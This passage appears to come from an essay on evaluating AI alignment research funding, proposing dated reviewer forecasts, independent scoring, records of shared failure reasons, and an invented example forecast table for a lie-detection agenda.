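*Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using experiments to improve evaluation methods, for example by studying how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. If researchers learned which early tests predict behaviour in later models, reviewers would have some evidence about whether a project will improve safety, as well as whether it will deliver what it proposes. Researchers can start now, because they can check methods developed on one generation of models against the next.

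Fast feedback therefore gives alignment reviewers an advantage over drug developers in judging whether a project will deliver, at least when it targets faults that researchers can already measure. For scalable oversight and similar agendas, reviewers may get plenty of practice forecasting benchmark results without ever practicing on the outcomes that matter most. The language models that predicted the results of AI experiments have the same limitation, because they were trained and tested on benchmark scores.

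### Records a funder could start keeping now

A funder could begin by asking each reviewer for separate, dated forecasts before any discussion. Open Philanthropy's form is a good model, with columns for the probability, event, deadline and eventual score. Each forecast has to be worded exactly enough for someone else to score it years later. The invented example below is for an agenda on detecting when a model is lying.

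| Forecast | What it measures | Probability | Check by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method detects at least 80% of lies in a sealed test on a current model, with at most 5% false alarms | Delivery | 60% | End of 2027 |
| If so, an independent team gets the same result | Delivery | 70% | Mid-2028 |
| If so, the method also meets the target on a leading model released in 2029 | Early evidence of safety benefit | 30% | End of 2029 |

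A funder can score the last forecast within a few years, but it covers only part of the question of whether the method will work on a system much more capable than its supervisors. To make the later tests possible, the funder should keep the code, the sealed test and the exact versions of the models, as far as their owners allow.

Individual projects and milestones are better units for these records than whole agendas because they provide more outcomes. A funder needs about 47 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between scores and delivery. Detecting the correlation of 0.18 between scores and overall value would take about 240 outcomes, more than twice the number of research areas on O'Brien and colleagues' list.

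Someone other than the grant officer should score the forecasts, including those for projects that produced nothing public. The funder should also record which agendas each reviewer works on and why any project stopped early. It should keep the scores of rejected proposals and check later whether other funders supported those proposals. Funding a few borderline proposals by lottery would give better evidence.

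Reviewers should also write down the most likely reason that each agenda would fail to make later systems safer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that many safety techniques may share weaknesses. All but one of the alignment methods it reviewed could fail because good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. If two agendas each have a 30% chance of working and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one works is 51%. If they would fail for the same reason, it is 30%. A funder that ranks agendas one at a time could easily fill its budget with agendas that share a weakness. A list of expected reasons for failure would let it see this beforehand.

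Existing surveys could also be used to test experts' predictions. O'Brien and colleagues collected their ratings between December 2024 and March 2025. They asked respondents what $10 million could achieve in two years and which indicators would best measure progress in each area. In 2027, independent judges could use those indicators to assess the areas that received about $10 million in extra funding. There may be only a few such areas, but the ratings are already recorded, so nobody can revise them with hindsight.
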